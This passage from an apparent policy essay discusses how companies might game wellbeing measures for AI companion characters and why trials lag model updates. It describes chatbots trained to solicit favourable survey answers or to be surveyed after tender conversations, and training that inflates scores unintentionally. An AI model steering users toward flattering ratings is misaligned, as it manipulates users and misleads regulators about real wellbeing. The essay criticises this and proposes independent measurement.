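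A company will be tempted to cheat on any measure that matters to it. If regulators rewarded high endorsement, a company could train its characters to ask users how glad they are to be here, or send the survey just after a tender conversation. Training can also inflate a score without anyone intending to deceive, as Meta found with version 12 of its characters' model. An outside body should therefore ask the questions, at times the company doesn't choose, and the company shouldn't train its models on the answers. Hours of sleep recorded by a phone are harder to influence with flattery than ratings are.

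Even honest measurement is slow. By the time a six-month trial ends, the chatbot it tested may no longer exist, because companies replace their models every few weeks or months. A company could keep a group of volunteers on one version until the study ends, as long as it still fixed anything dangerous, but those volunteers would miss improvements that everyone else gets.
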